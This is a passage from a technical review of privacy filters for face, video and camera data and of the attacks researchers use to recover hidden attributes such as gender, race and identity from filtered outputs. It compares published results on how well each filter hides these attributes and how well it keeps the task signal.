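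*Adversarial Representation Learning for Synthetic Replacement of Private Attributes* (Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues, 2020) adds a second step. A first network removes the smile and is trained to push a simulated attacker's guess towards even odds. A second network then picks "smiling" or "not smiling" at random and edits the face to match, so the recipient sees a definite expression that is unrelated to the real one. Everything else about the face should be preserved, within a limit on how much the picture may differ from the original.

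At the smallest limit, a smile classifier trained on ordinary photographs classified the face as having the painted expression 82.4% of the time, so the filter mostly hid the real smile from a recipient with standard software. But an attacker retrained on the filtered pictures identified the real expression 88.7% of the time, not far below the 92% or 93% that classifiers reach on unaltered CelebA faces. The retrained attacker's accuracy fell to 54.1%, near chance, only when the limit was 50 times as large. At that larger limit, the attacker was still right 69.2% of the time when the filter removed the smile without painting a new one, and 78.7% when it painted a new one without removing the original.

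Martinsson and colleagues explain why painting alone fails. If the random value matches the real expression, the second network can leave the picture as it is. If it doesn't match, the network has to edit the face, so an attacker who can detect editing can again reverse the visible expression to get the real one. Removing the smile from every picture first leaves signs of editing in all of them. The researchers also tried StarGAN, a general tool for changing facial attributes. Its results looked very convincing to people, but retrained attackers still recovered the hidden attributes about 90% of the time.

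The larger changes needed for privacy also damage what the filter should keep. Averaged over several other attributes, this method preserved more than the one-step filter at nearly every limit, but the advantage disappeared for some attributes at the most extreme settings. Some losses occur because facial attributes are correlated. Lipstick and gender are strongly correlated in CelebA, and replacing lipstick tended to change a gender classifier's output too.

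### A 2025 filter without a simulated attacker

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, argue that the simulated attacker is the root of the problem and drop it. Their filter sends a photograph of someone else. It holds a fixed set of 4,096 training pictures, and a neural network gives each of them a similarity score to the new photograph, between −1 and 1. The filter then picks a substitute at random, with odds

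probability of a substitute ∝ e^(similarity ÷ 0.01)

A substitute whose score is 0.01 higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

Training adjusts the scores toward three goals. The substitutes for men, taken together, should spread over as much of the set as possible, and so should those for women, so that any substitute could stand for a man or a woman. The substitute should have the same smile and age labels as the original. Each face should also lead to only a few substitutes, so that other features might be preserved.

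Chen and colleagues tested privacy by giving a new attacker the finished filter and its training data. They tested six adversarially trained filters this way, including one made with the 2019 method of Bertran's group. All six had to hide gender and preserve smile and age on CelebA, but they were not trained to preserve whether the mouth was open.

| Pictures | Gender (hidden) | Smile (kept) | Age (kept) | Mouth open |
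|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rate | 59.4% | 50.8% | 75.2% | 51.1% |
| Unfiltered | 98.9% | 92.9% | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Six older filters | 92.2–98.8% | 82.8–92.8% | 81.0–87.6% | 77.3–93.7% |
| PASS | 61.3% | 92.2% | 85.2% | 79.9% |

The leakiest of the older filters scored 0.73 on the leakage formula of Stadler and colleagues. PASS scored 0.05 and kept the smile almost intact.

The older filters might have done somewhat better with a stronger trade-off weight. Researchers who rerun earlier methods for comparison have little reason to tune them carefully, and a filter that leaves gender readable at 98.8%, against 98.9% without any filter, may have barely changed the pictures. Poor tuning can't explain a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues used readings from phone motion sensors and reported results for both simulated and fresh attackers. The simulated attackers identified gender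 57% to 65% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 57%, so the training had succeeded by its own measure. Most of that apparent privacy disappeared against fresh attackers, new classifiers that identified gender 80% to 84% of the time on the same six filters.

PASS's own face test is stronger than most earlier ones because the attacker is new and knows the filter. But the attacker is given only one substitute at a time, so the test can miss leaks in an app that takes many pictures of the same person. Suppose there are four substitutes, A, B, C and D. Half the women get A or B at random, and the other half get C or D. Half the men get A or C, and the other half get B or D. Each substitute is equally likely to stand for a man or a woman, so a single picture doesn't reveal the person's sex. But someone who sends A and later B must be a woman, and someone who sends A and later C must be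 a man. The training goals do not prevent this, and the goal of using few substitutes for each face may encourage it.

Substitution also removes one of the main reasons to send a picture, which is that a human labeller can correct the phone's mistakes. The network on the phone has to recognise a smile before it can choose a smiling stranger, so the labeller sees only a face that matches the phone's judgement. The strangers are also real people, and their faces go to the recipient.

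### What a builder can establish

Builders have no reason to exaggerate a leak, so the doubt is about attacks that fail. Chen and colleagues express it in a formula:

information in the output − information the attacker finds = average distance between the attacker's probabilities and the best possible ones

The distance is never negative, so any attacker's result is a lower limit on the leak. Replacing the simulated attacker with a fresh one usually raises this limit, but the actual leak may still be higher.

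This helps explain why published results for one method can differ so much. *MaSS* (2024) reports that on Adience, another face dataset, the attributes its adversarially trained filter hid could be predicted no better than by guessing. In the CelebA test of PASS, a fresh attacker identified gender from MaSS's output 97.7% of the time. The faces and settings differed, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but a buyer who had read only the first would be badly misled about what to expect.

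PASS allows a tester to avoid this difficulty without using a classifier. It always outputs one of 4,096 known pictures, and its network gives the probability of choosing each one. With enough labelled faces, a tester can calculate how often each picture replaces a man's face and how often a woman's, and so estimate the accuracy of the best possible attack on a single picture. A filter that repaints pixels has far too many possible outputs for this calculation.

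Builders also cannot test attributes for which they have no labels. Hamm's faces had no names attached, so the face experiment could not measure identity, and the PASS experiment on faces measured gender but not whether someone could recognise the sender. *GANonymization* (2023), a system for hiding identity while keeping emotional expressions, responds to a related problem. The paper notes that a min-max game mostly ignores traits that affect neither of its two goals, so skin colour, gender and age often remain visible in supposedly anonymous faces. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026) continues that line of work with still images.

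*FairDeFace* (2025), a set of tools for evaluating face-hiding methods, notes that the developers of several methods claimed that their methods preserve facial attributes or head pose but did not measure this.

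## Experiments with video and with filters built into the camera

A video gives an attacker many pictures of the same person, so a filter has to protect that person even when the attacker combines them. Suppose a filter hides a face by adding fresh random noise to each frame. If the person sits still, the attacker can average n frames and reduce the noise to 1/√n of its strength in a single frame. Thirty seconds of ordinary video has 900 frames, so averaging them all reduces the noise to a thirtieth.

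Video also records movement, including how fast a smile spreads and fades. The same motion may reveal both the task signal and the person's identity.

### Recognising people by how their faces move

Viewers can recognise people from facial movement alone. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) describes work by Hill and Johnston in which viewers recognised individuals from recorded movements transferred to neutral animated heads.

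Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features*, used a 3D head model that describes a face with separate lists of numbers for its shape, expression and pose. For each video frame, they kept 100 numbers for expression and three for the jaw, and discarded the rest. They then trained a network to name the speaker in clips from the recorded video calls of 1,429 people. With up to 30 seconds of movement per clip, it named the right speaker 61.1% of the time, compared with about 0.07% for random guessing.

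Accuracy depends heavily on when the attacker's examples were recorded. It was 94.7% for the 678 speakers whose training and test clips came from the same call, and 51.0% for the other 751, whose clips came from different calls. Lighting and camera angle probably explain part of the gap, because they can shift the estimated expression in the same direction throughout a call. The lower figure better indicates what an attacker could do with recordings from different days.

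Even that figure may partly reflect appearance. If someone's mouth naturally turns up at the corners, the software may record a slight permanent smile, and the network can then recognise the person by the shape of their mouth instead of its movement. Chapariniya and colleagues checked how far each person's estimated face shape drifted between calls, and found that recognition was worse where the shape drifted more. But this check can't detect an error that is the same in every call, such as a permanent smile.

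They didn't test smiles separately, and they list smile dynamics among the patterns still to be investigated. The review *Something in the way they move* suggests that a characteristic smile may help people recognize someone they know. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how often a stranger's software could identify someone from a smile. Developers have a legitimate reason to build such software. *Unveil the Mask* (2026) uses facial movement to verify who is operating an animated avatar.

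A filter that sends only the task answer can leak identity too, if it answers often or in detail. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) tested this with gaze direction in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*. They rounded each estimated direction to one of 128 boxes, of which only 28 occurred in the test data. An attacker who had labelled examples from the same 36 people could identify the person from a single box 38.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. With the unrounded direction, accuracy rose to 72.6%. The examples and test frames came from the same recordings, so headset position and what each person was looking at may account for much of the attacker's accuracy.

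A yes-or-no smile answer reveals much less at any one moment. But if an app logs it 30 times a second, the log shows when every smile began and how long it lasted. An app that only needs a daily count can avoid this by counting smiles on the phone.

### An adapter that alters video features

Companies that analyse video often run each clip once through a large neural network, called a video encoder, and keep the resulting feature vector for later tasks. Those vectors can reveal skin colour, gender and clothing. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *Privacy Beyond Pixels*, add a small network, the adapter, that alters each clip's vector without changing its length. Training leaves the encoder unchanged, so nobody has to retrain a model that took millions of videos to build. At the start of training, the adapter passes every vector through unchanged.

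The training needs no labels for gender or race. It takes two random frames from a clip and repeats each one to make two motionless clips. The person's skin colour and clothes are the same in both, as is the background, while the action has usually moved on. Whatever makes the two clips easy to match is therefore likely to be appearance. A standard formula measures this:

matching loss = −log (similarity of the two clips ÷ sum of similarities to all clips in the batch)

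Researchers normally train networks to lower this loss, so that two views of one video get similar vectors. Fioresi and colleagues train the adapter to raise it. On its own, this would wreck the features, so two other terms pull the other way:

total loss = a × consistency loss + b × task loss − c × matching loss

The task loss measures performance on the tasks that the features must still support, such as naming the action in a clip. The consistency loss is the squared distance between a feature vector before and after the adapter. It keeps the features close to the originals so that they remain useful for tasks not included in training. The weights a, b and c set how much each loss counts.

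The researchers measured leakage by training new classifiers on the altered vectors and scoring them by average precision. Each classifier ranks the pictures by how likely they are to show an attribute, and its score is high if the pictures that do show it come first. The table gives results for two of the three encoders they tested.

| Features | Private attributes (lower is better) | Kinetics400 actions | UCF101 actions | Timing of actions | Unusual events |
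|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, original | 63.6 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 25.3 | 77.7 |
| I3D, adapted | 41.1 | 62.1 | 90.1 | 24.9 | 75.7 |
| VideoMAE-B, original | 70.5 | 74.9 | 96.8 | 60.8 | 85.8 |
| VideoMAE-B, adapted | 49.9 | 74.2 | 96.1 | 60.5 | 85.1 |

Task performance drops very little. TeD-SPAD, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, altered the pixels instead. With the I3D encoder, it left the attribute score at 52.3 and cut accuracy on UCF101 to 76.6%.

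The paper's headline figure, a 35% reduction in leakage, is the relative drop in the attribute score from 63.6 to 41.1 on still pictures, which resemble the motionless clips used in training. On two collections of real video clips, the score fell much less, from 76.4 to 70.5 and from 75.9 to 69.6. Random guessing would score 58.3 and 58.7 on these collections, so the attacker kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. A version trained with attribute labels did no better.

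Movement is a harder problem for this method because its privacy term only compares still frames. Fioresi and colleagues tested whether the features could identify people by their walk, using CASIA-B, a collection of walking videos. The original features scored 69.7% and the adapted ones 53.5%. Without the consistency loss, the score fell to 26.7%, but the adapter overfitted to the one task it had trained on. Its score for locating actions in time, which it had not trained on, fell from 60.8 to 3.8. The consistency loss keeps the features useful for new tasks, but it also keeps much of the information in a person's walk. A filter for one fixed task could drop it. The researchers did not test facial movement, and their walking test compared vectors directly, without retraining an attacker.

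They also tested two attacks that try to reverse the adapter. In the first, a reversal model trained on pairs of original and altered vectors recovered the actions, but attribute scores stayed at 58.8 and 58.4, about the level of guessing. They count this as robustness, but a classifier working directly on the altered vectors had already scored about 70, so the reversal model must have lost some of the attribute information. In the second, the attacker had the adapter itself and searched for an original vector that would produce the observed output. Attribute scores rose to 73.7 and 72.6, recovering about half of what the adapter had appeared to remove.

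Fioresi and colleagues call that second attack unrealistic in most deployments. Their view is reasonable if the adapter stays on a company's server, but then the company also holds the original video. If the adapter runs on people's phones to protect them from the company, the company can easily get a copy. The phone would also have to run the large encoder.

### Learned noise for event cameras

The pixels in an event camera report only changes in brightness, so its output is mostly a record of movement. Neural networks have reconstructed recognisable greyscale images from this output and identified the people in them. Engineers had earlier considered the output inherently private because people find it hard to read.

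Bendig, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *AnonyNoise*, built a learned filter for such cameras. They divide each recording into five time slices and count the brightenings and darkenings at each pixel. A small network then decides how much random noise each count should get:

filtered count = original count + noise strength × random number

Bendig and colleagues trained this network against a simulated attacker that tried to identify the person, then retrained the attacker and the task classifier on the finished filter's output. They tested the filter on two tasks, recognising hand gestures and recognising seven emotions from a close-up of one eye.

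| Recordings | Gesture accuracy | Identification, 6 people | Emotion accuracy | Identification, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 92.4% | 98.3% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| AnonyNoise | 80.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 25.0% |

Random guessing would identify the right person about 17% of the time among six people and 5% among 20. The retrained attacker still did more than twice as well as guessing in one test and five times as well in the other. The emotion task, which is the closer of the two to detecting a smile, lost over 21 percentage points. A filter that only had to preserve whether someone is happy might lose less.

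Learning where to put the noise helped with gestures. Plain noise strong enough to reduce identification accuracy to 36.7% also reduced gesture accuracy to 66.3%. The evidence is weaker for emotions. The strongest plain noise gave 55.0% accuracy on emotions and 32.5% on identification, but the identification test had only 40 recordings, so this was only three more correct identifications than with learned noise.

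Bendig and colleagues also trained a denoising network together with the attacker. Denoising raised identification by up to 11 points with plain noise but hardly at all with AnonyNoise. This is a serious test, but the attacker had only one recording to match at a time. Someone with several filtered recordings of the same person could combine them, as in the averaging example, to reduce the protection the noise offers.

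### A detector that leaves people out

Robots and navigation apps find their position by matching distinctive points in one picture with points in others. Each point has a descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises the image around it. Reversal models can turn the points and descriptors back into a picture, including any people in it.

*Misanthrope* (Vultaggio, Djindjic and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that avoids choosing points on people. An existing detector maps where it would place its points. The researchers erase the parts of the map that cover people and train a copy of the detector to reproduce the rest. In their tests, people disappeared from the reconstructed pictures, and when the new detector did pick a point on a person, it wasn't on the face. The new detector also ignored the statues at the Lincoln Memorial and Mount Rushmore, which made it worse at matching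 photographs of them.

This is no use for detecting smiles, but leaving information out avoids a weakness of hiding it. *DescOver* (2026) tested whether someone could protect an image by mixing its descriptors with decoys from other images. Software could mostly separate the real descriptors from the decoys and recover where the real ones belonged, as long as the decoys did not outnumber them.

### Filtering light before it reaches the sensor

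All the filters described so far start from a complete recording, which anyone who breaks into the camera can steal. Popular Science's *This camera turns people into stick figures to preserve privacy* describes PrivacyLens, a research device that removed faces, skin colour and other identifying features from its images with a reported success rate of 99.1%. PrivacyLens still has to capture the person before it can remove these features. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes the choice between software filters and filters built into the camera as mainly a choice of whom to trust.

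Sepehri, Pad and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Image Acquisition Using Trainable Optical Kernel*, designed an optical filter that changes the light before it reaches the sensor, keeping smiles and suppressing gender. The filter is a mask of 100 by 100 cells inside the camera, each of which lets through anything from none to all of the light. Each point of the scene casts a copy of the mask's pattern on the sensor instead of a sharp dot, and the sensor records the sum of the overlapping copies. Many image networks perform the same operation, called convolution, in their first layer, so training can adjust the mask as if it were part of the network.

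The researchers trained masks in two ways. One used a smile classifier and a simulated attacker that guessed gender. The other had no simulated attacker; it compared pairs of filtered faces, pulling the recordings of a man and a woman closer together and pushing those of two men or two women apart. Both were then tested against a retrained attacker who knew the mask exactly. These are the results with VGG11, one of the two network designs they tried:

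| Mask | Smile accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rate | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Trained for smiles only | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| Trained with a simulated attacker | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Trained on pairs | 86.6% | 72.8% |

The paper's best-known result is that the mask removes 65.1% of gender content at a cost of 7.3% of smile content. Both figures come from the mask trained on pairs, and "content" means accuracy above the chance rate:

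content removed = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − chance rate)

The filter removed 65.1% of above-chance accuracy on gender (21.5 of 33.0 points) and 7.3% on smiles (2.9 of 39.5 points). The retrained attacker still identified gender 11.5 points above chance. By the leakage formula of Stadler and colleagues, the leak fell from 0.62 to 0.25.

Sepehri and colleagues also trained a network to rebuild the faces from the sensor readings. Judging the results by eye, they usually couldn't tell the person's gender, but they generally could when the mask had been trained for smiles alone. This test is weaker than the one with the retrained attacker, because the rebuilding network was small and was trained to minimise the average error per pixel, which tends to produce blurry faces.

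The researchers did not test whether the mask hides identity. They argued that gender is harder to hide than identity, so a mask that hides gender will also remove most of the identity information. But two women can differ in many ways unrelated to gender, and the training does not require the mask to hide those differences.

The paper includes a photograph of a prototype, but the accuracy figures come from a simulation. The researchers shrank ordinary digital photographs from CelebA to 64 by 64 grey pixels and calculated the mask's effect on them. A journal version, *Privacy-Preserving Image Acquisition for Neural Vision Systems* (Sepehri, Pad and colleagues, 2022), again reports a reduction of around 65%.

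### What optics destroy and what they scramble

In the 2021 paper, Sepehri and colleagues wrote that the suppressed information is "unretrievable by any sort of privacy attack" because it never enters the digital domain. This is true only of information the optics destroy. The retrained attacker scored 72.8%, so some of the gender information did reach the sensor. Their plans for future work included a way to restrict training to mathematically irreversible masks.

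Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, give a formula that separates the two cases. Any scene is a sum of basic patterns, and for fixed optics these can be chosen so that each reaches the sensor independently, multiplied by its own strength s. If P is the pattern's power in the scene and σ² is the variance of the sensor's noise, then

information reaching the sensor ≤ the sum, over all patterns, of ½ log₂(1 + s²P ÷ σ²) bits

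Suppose a pattern that helps to reveal gender has a power of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the optics reduce the pattern to a tenth of its amplitude, up to 3.3 bits of information about it still get through, and anyone who knows the optics can amplify it back to its original strength. If they reduce it to a thousandth, at most 0.007 bits get through, and the pattern is practically lost in the noise.

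In a camera, the noise comes after the mask, so a pattern that the mask makes faint can be lost in the noise. This is an advantage over the digital masks of Whitehill and Movellan, which could make gender faint without deleting it. But video weakens this protection. Averaging 10,000 frames of an unmoving scene, about five and a half minutes of video, reduces independent noise to a hundredth of its original level, and the limit for the faintest pattern returns to 3.3 bits. A real attacker would recover less, because people move and sensors have errors that don't average out. Averaging can't recover a pattern whose strength is exactly zero.

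Some optical designs mostly scramble the image. Lensless cameras replace the lens with a patterned mask that spreads light from each point over the sensor, so their raw images look like noise. In *LenslessFace* (2024), an ordinary face-verification program was right 51.2% of the time on such images, where guessing gives 50%. But the LenslessFace system is designed to verify identity from these images, using a network trained on them.

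Vimalkanth and Mitra compared simulated lensless pictures of eyes with ordinary ones. Their attacker correctly identified which of 36 people was pictured in 96.7% of the lensless pictures and 97.7% of the ordinary ones. Six simple measurements of position and brightness were enough to reach 95.5%, so the attack may rely largely on how each person wore the headset. If so, identification would be harder on another day, but the lensless optics hid almost nothing from software.

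Optics that record less detail can protect faces better. *Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification* (2022) reports that an attacker could reconstruct discernible faces from a lensless sensor with 96 by 128 pixels, but not from one with 24 by 32. *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024) tests a lens learned to hide identity. An image-restoring model recovered faces from ordinary 16 by 16 pixel pictures, but not from pictures taken through the lens. That comparison favours the lens, because the model had been trained to enlarge small pictures but not to restore pictures from this lens. An attacker with access to the camera can photograph a point of light to measure how the lens spreads it, then use the measurement to sharpen the pictures.

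Lian and colleagues accept that fixed optics face this limit, so their camera bends the light in a new random way for each frame and stores the encrypted setting as a key. Software can restore the frame with the key, but an attacker without it doesn't know which blur to undo. They built a prototype and used it to record projected photographs of faces.

Their strongest attackers trained models to reverse the blurring, using 10,304 pairs of blurred and clear pictures. The researchers scored the restored faces by how often a recogniser rated two pictures of the same person as more alike than pictures of two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Frames restored with the key scored 0.91, while the best reversal model scored 0.67, counting only the restored pictures in which software could find a face.

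This camera protects pictures that someone may need to see later, such as evidence of damage in a rented flat. It is closer to encryption than to a task-specific filter, because whoever has the key gets the whole face back. Lian and colleagues report that software can count people from the blurred frames without the key. They don't report training a classifier to detect gender or identity directly from those frames, and their reconstruction attacks work on one frame at a time. A video would give the attacker many differently blurred views of the same face, which usually makes the blur easier to undo.

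### Cameras with a handful of pixels

Another way to destroy information is to take very few measurements. Klotz and Nayar (2025), in *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels*, built a camera with 24 light detectors, each behind its own printed mask. Each detector outputs one number, the total light that passes through its mask. They trained the mask patterns together with a network that processes these numbers, so that each detector measures something useful for the task.

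With eight detectors, the camera identified which of five lights in a room were on with 94.0% accuracy, without a direct view of them. Another eight-detector version estimated the speed of traffic to within about 2.3 miles per hour. In a simulation, two detectors counted the people in a room about as well as an ordinary camera with 4,096 pixels.

Klotz and Nayar also simulated an attack on identity. They took 16 masks designed for counting people, filled the view with a face, and retrained the network to recognise 100 people. It was right 2.0% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. They say this does not prove that privacy is guaranteed. Taking only a small number of measurements is not enough by itself to hide identity. Vimalkanth and Mitra compressed their lensless eye pictures to eight numbers each and still identified 93.2% of them correctly. They had calculated those numbers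 to preserve as much of the variation between pictures as possible, whereas Klotz and Nayar designed their masks to count people.

None of these cameras detects smiles, but the mathematics is the same as in Hamm's linear filter, which replaced a face with as few as 10 weighted sums of its pixels. A detector behind a mask computes one such sum. Since a mask can't apply a negative weight, a sum that includes negative weights would need two detectors, with one reading subtracted from the other. Ten sums would therefore need at most 20 detectors, fewer than Klotz and Nayar's camera has. However, Hamm's faces had already been lined up by the eyes and mouth. A camera that never records the whole face can't find and straighten it before filtering, as software can, so the person would have to hold still in the right place or the masks would have to work for faces in many positions.

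Nobody can change a printed mask remotely, which is another advantage over software. Klotz and Nayar suggest replacing it with a liquid-crystal display so that the same camera could switch between tasks. The prototype that Sepehri and colleagues pictured also uses a programmable mask. Anyone who controls such a camera's software could load a mask that lets more of the face through.

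## Attacks that recover discarded information from filtered data

Most attackers can't change the filter, so they have to work with its output. In the basic attack, the attacker runs labelled faces through the filter, trains a classifier on the outputs, and applies it to a victim's filtered picture or feature vector. Pittaluga's and Chen's groups tested their own filters this way. Other researchers have since strengthened this attack, and some have rebuilt whole faces from feature vectors.

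### What the attacker needs

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, say the attacker must be able to feed pictures into the filter and read its outputs, and must have a set of labelled faces. The attacker doesn't need to see the filter's internal settings, and the labelled faces need not come from the same source as the victim's picture. A public collection such as CelebA is enough to infer gender. To identify the person, the attacker needs labelled pictures of every candidate, perhaps from social media or a staff directory.

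*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which presents a defence, argues that filtered outputs alone are not enough for an attack, because the attacker must also obtain the sensitive labels and match them to those outputs. That requirement would stop a thief who stole an archive of outputs without a copy of the filter, but not someone who can install the app and run it on faces whose labels they already know. The app company may not even need to run such faces if its customers have told it their names and dates of birth.

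A filter's accuracy at its own task does not show how well such an attack will work. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a smile classifier whose second-to-last layer outputs a vector of 512 numbers. The experimenters appended another facial attribute to that vector and extended the last layer to ignore the addition. Every smile prediction stayed the same, but anyone with access to the vector could now read the attribute.

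### What a gender classifier gives away

A network can retain extra information even if nobody deliberately put it there. Song and Shmatikov trained small neural networks to tell men from women, then tried to recover race and identity from the 64 numbers in the layer just before the answer. They tested race on UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 face pictures, and identity on 74,000 pictures of 500 people from a set called FaceScrub. The attacker had about 9,000 labelled faces for race and 30,000 for identity (some 60 per person), half as many as the network had trained on.

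The attacker got race right 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% by chance, and named the right person 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. Knowing gender alone can't explain either result, because race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the pictures, and knowing a person's gender can at most double the chance of naming them, to about 2.8%.

Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. They compared a network trained to classify gender with one trained to classify race, and found that the early layers had learned very similar features. They suspect that varied training pictures lead a network to learn general-purpose descriptions of faces that are useful for many other tasks.

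Song and Shmatikov then retrained the gender networks against a simulated attacker. Gender accuracy barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.2% on one dataset and from 98.8% to 97.9% on the other. A fresh attacker's accuracy fell to 53.3% for race but only to 30.2% for identity. Giving privacy more weight in training lowered gender accuracy on FaceScrub with little effect on the attacker, and on UTKFace it made the attacker more accurate. They suggest that the simulated attacker may have dominated the training so much that it undermined the filtering.

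Earlier researchers had reported much smaller leaks after training against a simulated attacker, but they tested with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than that attacker. Hamm's test of the minimax filter had the same weakness. Song and Shmatikov used the same network design for the simulated attacker and the test classifier.

### De-censoring

Song and Shmatikov's stronger attack, de-censoring, translates filtered vectors into unfiltered ones before guessing. To find out someone's race, the attacker does the following:

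1. Train a new network to recognise race in ordinary, unfiltered faces.
2. Run each labelled face through both the filter and the new network, which gives a filtered vector and an unfiltered vector for the same face.
3. Train a small translator network to turn the filtered vector into the unfiltered one, by reducing the squared distance between its output and the real unfiltered vector.
4. Train a classifier to read race from the translated vectors.
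5. Put the victim's filtered vector through the translator and then the classifier.

Like a reversal model, the translator can't restore information that the filter removed. It probably helps because the attacker can learn more from an unfiltered vector, whose many numbers already separate the races well, than from a race label, which gives only one fact about each training face.

| Filter | Race | Race, de-censored | Identity | Identity, de-censored |
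|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rate | 42.5% | | 1.4% | |
| None | 62.2% | | 33.7% | |
| Adversarial training | 53.3% | 59.4% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Information-theoretic | 53.3% | 54.3% | 10.6% | 16.4% |

For race, de-censoring recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that adversarial training had removed. For identity, de-censoring was more accurate on the filtered vectors than the basic attack was on the unfiltered ones. The basic attack must therefore have missed much of the identity information in the unfiltered vectors, so its 33.7% result understates the original leak.

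The filter in the last row has no simulated attacker. It tries to maximise

information about the task − β × information about the picture − λ × information about the sensitive attribute

where β and λ are weights that the builder chooses. The network describes each face by an average and a spread for every number in the vector, then draws the actual values at random. The middle term penalises it for keeping any detail of the picture, whether or not anyone has labelled that detail as sensitive. Song and Shmatikov think this is why de-censoring gained less against it.

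The extra protection lowered gender accuracy to 88.2% on UTKFace and 97.7% on FaceScrub. The filter was also hard to tune. Raising β reduced the leak but could stop the network from learning its task, and raising λ stopped the network from learning on both face sets without reducing the leak. In a harder test, the network had to name people without revealing whether two faces came from the same photograph. Naming accuracy dropped from 77.3% to 29.6%, and the attacker was still right 82.0% of the time, when chance was 68.5%.

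The same experiments had a more encouraging result for narrow filters. Without a filter, an attacker could identify the exact type of scene 31.0% of the time from a network that only had to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. The information-theoretic filter cut that to 2.3%, and de-censoring raised it only to 3.1%. Knowing only whether the scene was indoors or outdoors would let an attacker guess correctly up to about 2.7% of the time. The filter lowered accuracy on the original task by less than two percentage points.

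Song and Shmatikov conclude that there may be no set of features that reveals gender accurately without also revealing race or identity. Their experiments show only that two training methods failed on small networks, though Stadler and colleagues later proved a related limit.

### Attributes missing from the training data

A simulated attacker can't learn to recognise a trait that never varies in its training pictures. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and then tried to infer race from the vectors the classifiers produced for White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as the 62.2% for a network trained on all races. The classifiers had learned features that distinguish races even though each was trained on only one.

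Song and Shmatikov wrote that no known technique could censor an attribute the builder had not anticipated. All the techniques they considered required a list of attributes to hide and training pictures that showed them. This is a serious weakness of adversarial training, because a builder can't list everything a future attacker might look for. It matters less for defences that limit all the information in the output, such as sending only a one-bit answer.

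### Rebuilding the picture

Xiao, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations*, designed a defence that needs no list of attributes. Their simulated attacker is a reversal model, which tries to rebuild the photograph from the feature vector. The training reduces

task error − λ × reconstruction error

so the network gains by making the photograph harder to rebuild, as long as it can still do its task.

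The researchers tested the network against attackers who could run it on as many of their own pictures as they liked. One attacker reconstructed the face, and the researchers used a face-recognition program to measure its similarity to the original, with 1 for identical faces. A second attacker predicted the face-recognition vector directly. In the table, a task score of 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

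| Vector trained for | Task score | Rebuilt face, similarity | Predicted vector, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 facial attributes | 0.641 | 0.585 | 0.835 |
| 40 attributes, with defence | 0.612 | 0.513 | 0.574 |
| Smile only | 0.851 | 0.460 | 0.494 |
| Smile only, with defence | 0.862 | 0.424 | 0.489 |

Training a network to predict only smiles protected faces more than the defence did, and adding the defence to that network helped little. Faces reconstructed from the network's vectors looked like an average face, either smiling or not smiling. Xiao and colleagues explain that a network trained to predict one attribute already discards most other information about the face.

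The similarity scores have no clear zero point. In another experiment, the researchers made the defence so strong that the vectors no longer predicted any of the 40 attributes, and the two similarities were still 0.294 and 0.374. The smile-only scores are higher, so some likeness may have survived. The scores don't measure how often a recogniser would have picked the right person.

A vector can still contain information about gender or race when the face rebuilt from it looks average. A reversal model trained to reduce pixel error blends the possible faces when several fit the vector. If a vector makes it 60% likely that the person is a man, the model produces a face between a man's and a woman's, while a classifier would label the person a man and do better than chance. Stadler and colleagues found racial information in the vectors of a smile classifier. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that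 skin colour in the rebuilt pictures might still reveal ethnicity, and that defeating a reversal model doesn't remove the information from the vector.

The layer at which the phone stops processing also matters. Without the defence, Xiao and colleagues' reversal model scored 0.98 on vectors from the first layer of the 40-attribute network and 0.54 on vectors from the last. With the defence, it scored 0.36 and 0.51, and performance on the task dropped little. In Song and Shmatikov's experiments, however, adversarial training at its strongest setting lowered gender accuracy by 45 points when applied to the first layer and by less than one point when applied to the last.

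### Portraits from face-recognition vectors

Image generators have made rebuilt faces far more realistic. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) use an existing generator, IPA-FaceID, which draws a portrait from a face-recognition vector. Because IPA-FaceID accepts vectors from only one recogniser, they run public face photographs through both that recogniser and the one under attack, then train a small network to translate between the two kinds of vector. The attack is a form of de-censoring in which a portrait generator replaces the final classifier.

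The attacker needs a stolen vector and the ability to run the target system on other photographs. Han and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 faces that were new to the translator and generated five portraits of each. They counted how many portraits four other recognition programs accepted as the same person, with each program set to wrongly accept 1% of strangers.

On average, the programs accepted 77% to 84% of portraits made from the vectors of two ordinary recognition systems, and 68% to 84% of those made from the vectors of four systems designed for privacy. The privacy systems hide the visible face in the photograph before they process it, but the vector they produce still has to identify the person.

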